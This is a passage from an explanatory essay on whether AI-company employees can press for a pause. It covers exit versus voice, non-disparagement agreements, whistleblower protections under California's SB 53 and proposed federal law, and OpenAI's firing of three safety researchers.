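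Hassabis's condition for a pause is that every company and country take part. Amodei and Altman have both spoken in favour of coordination without saying how few partners they would accept. A company could publish its minimum number of partners without promising to stop alone. It would have to accept that a company that refused to join might take the lead, which is what Anthropic says it fears, so readers could judge from the number how much the company values safety. The companies would also need a way to check that the others had really paused.

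### Leaving or speaking up from inside

An employee who thinks a company is endangering people can either leave or stay and object. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options "exit" and "voice". After Jacob Coxon resigned, Umoh (2026) applied them to AI insiders in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*. Staying gives insiders access and influence, while leaving gives them freedom to speak. Umoh added that the longer people take part in something they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell principled dissent from an attempt to clear their names.

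A participant can both leave and speak out, as Coxon did. Hubinger stayed and spoke out, while Rotblat left but was not allowed to say why. Leaving without explanation may achieve little beyond avoiding personal complicity. Being able to leave can also make speaking out more effective, because managers have more reason to listen to a researcher who might quit and explain why.

The Anthropic employee who favours a moratorium works on making models more capable, and thinks this work is good on balance because it gives Anthropic more influence, despite the drawback of speeding up the race. But the employee would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at other companies felt the same way. This is a conditional pause for one person, with the same difficulty that nobody can tell whether enough people feel that way unless they say so. That is a good argument for the public statements that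 campaigners want.

Some campaigners think a mass resignation of safety researchers would shock officials into acting, because the companies point to safety research to justify the rest of their work. The DeepMind researcher doubted that it would. Many people who train models to follow instructions don't think much about extinction and would not resign, and a company could present their work to officials as alignment research. Those who resigned would then have to explain clearly and publicly why they left, or officials might not notice what the company had lost.

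### What employees may legally say

Staff who left OpenAI were less free to speak than they seemed, because the company asked them to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which are promises never to criticise it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign one in 2024 and that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. They add that the law had offered him little protection.

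That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from saying what worried them. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and building a dangerous AI system was generally legal.

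California's SB 53 has narrowed this gap since January 2026. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains what employees can now report:

| Who | What the law lets them report | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee | A breach of the law, including a company's false statements about catastrophic risk or failure to follow its own safety framework | Must have reasonable cause to believe it |
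| Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds |
| Contractors and outside evaluators | Nothing under this law | A full-time contractor might persuade a court to count them as an employee |

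The second row matters most for this debate, but its limits are hard to apply. An engineer can seldom calculate whether a new kind of accident would injure 40 people or 60, and it is unclear who counts as responsible for the risk. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a firm with revenue above $500 million, though the employee can also sue for damages.

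The law mainly protects employees who report to the authorities or to people inside the company. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, it also bans confidentiality agreements that would stop employees from speaking publicly. But LawAI lists warnings about catastrophic risk as protected when they go to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, and does not list journalists or the public. An employee who wants to post such a warning online would be wise to see a lawyer first.

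According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower protections, unlike most rules for frontier AI. But New York's general employment law already protects some people who report a danger to the public that isn't illegal.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, and it sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would give nearly the same protections and extend them to contractors. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, think Grassley's bill has most of what such a law needs but might not cover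 outside evaluators or employees who report breaches of state AI laws.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and of violating its policies on sensitive information, and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an evaluator that was investigating the Hugging Face incident, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material with outsiders.

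Two days before the firings, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Koch and two co-authors argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that a company under voluntary rules will share only what it wants to. Koch works with AI whistleblowers and was not a neutral observer. OpenAI has not published enough evidence for outsiders to judge who is right. The researchers' colleagues don't know either, and some may now say less to evaluators to be safe.

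Even a strong whistleblower law would cover only part of what the campaigners want. These laws protect employees who report facts about a danger or a broken rule. An employee who says in a podcast that the race should stop is giving an opinion, and may have no secret to report. The employer mostly decides whether that employee can keep speaking without losing the job.
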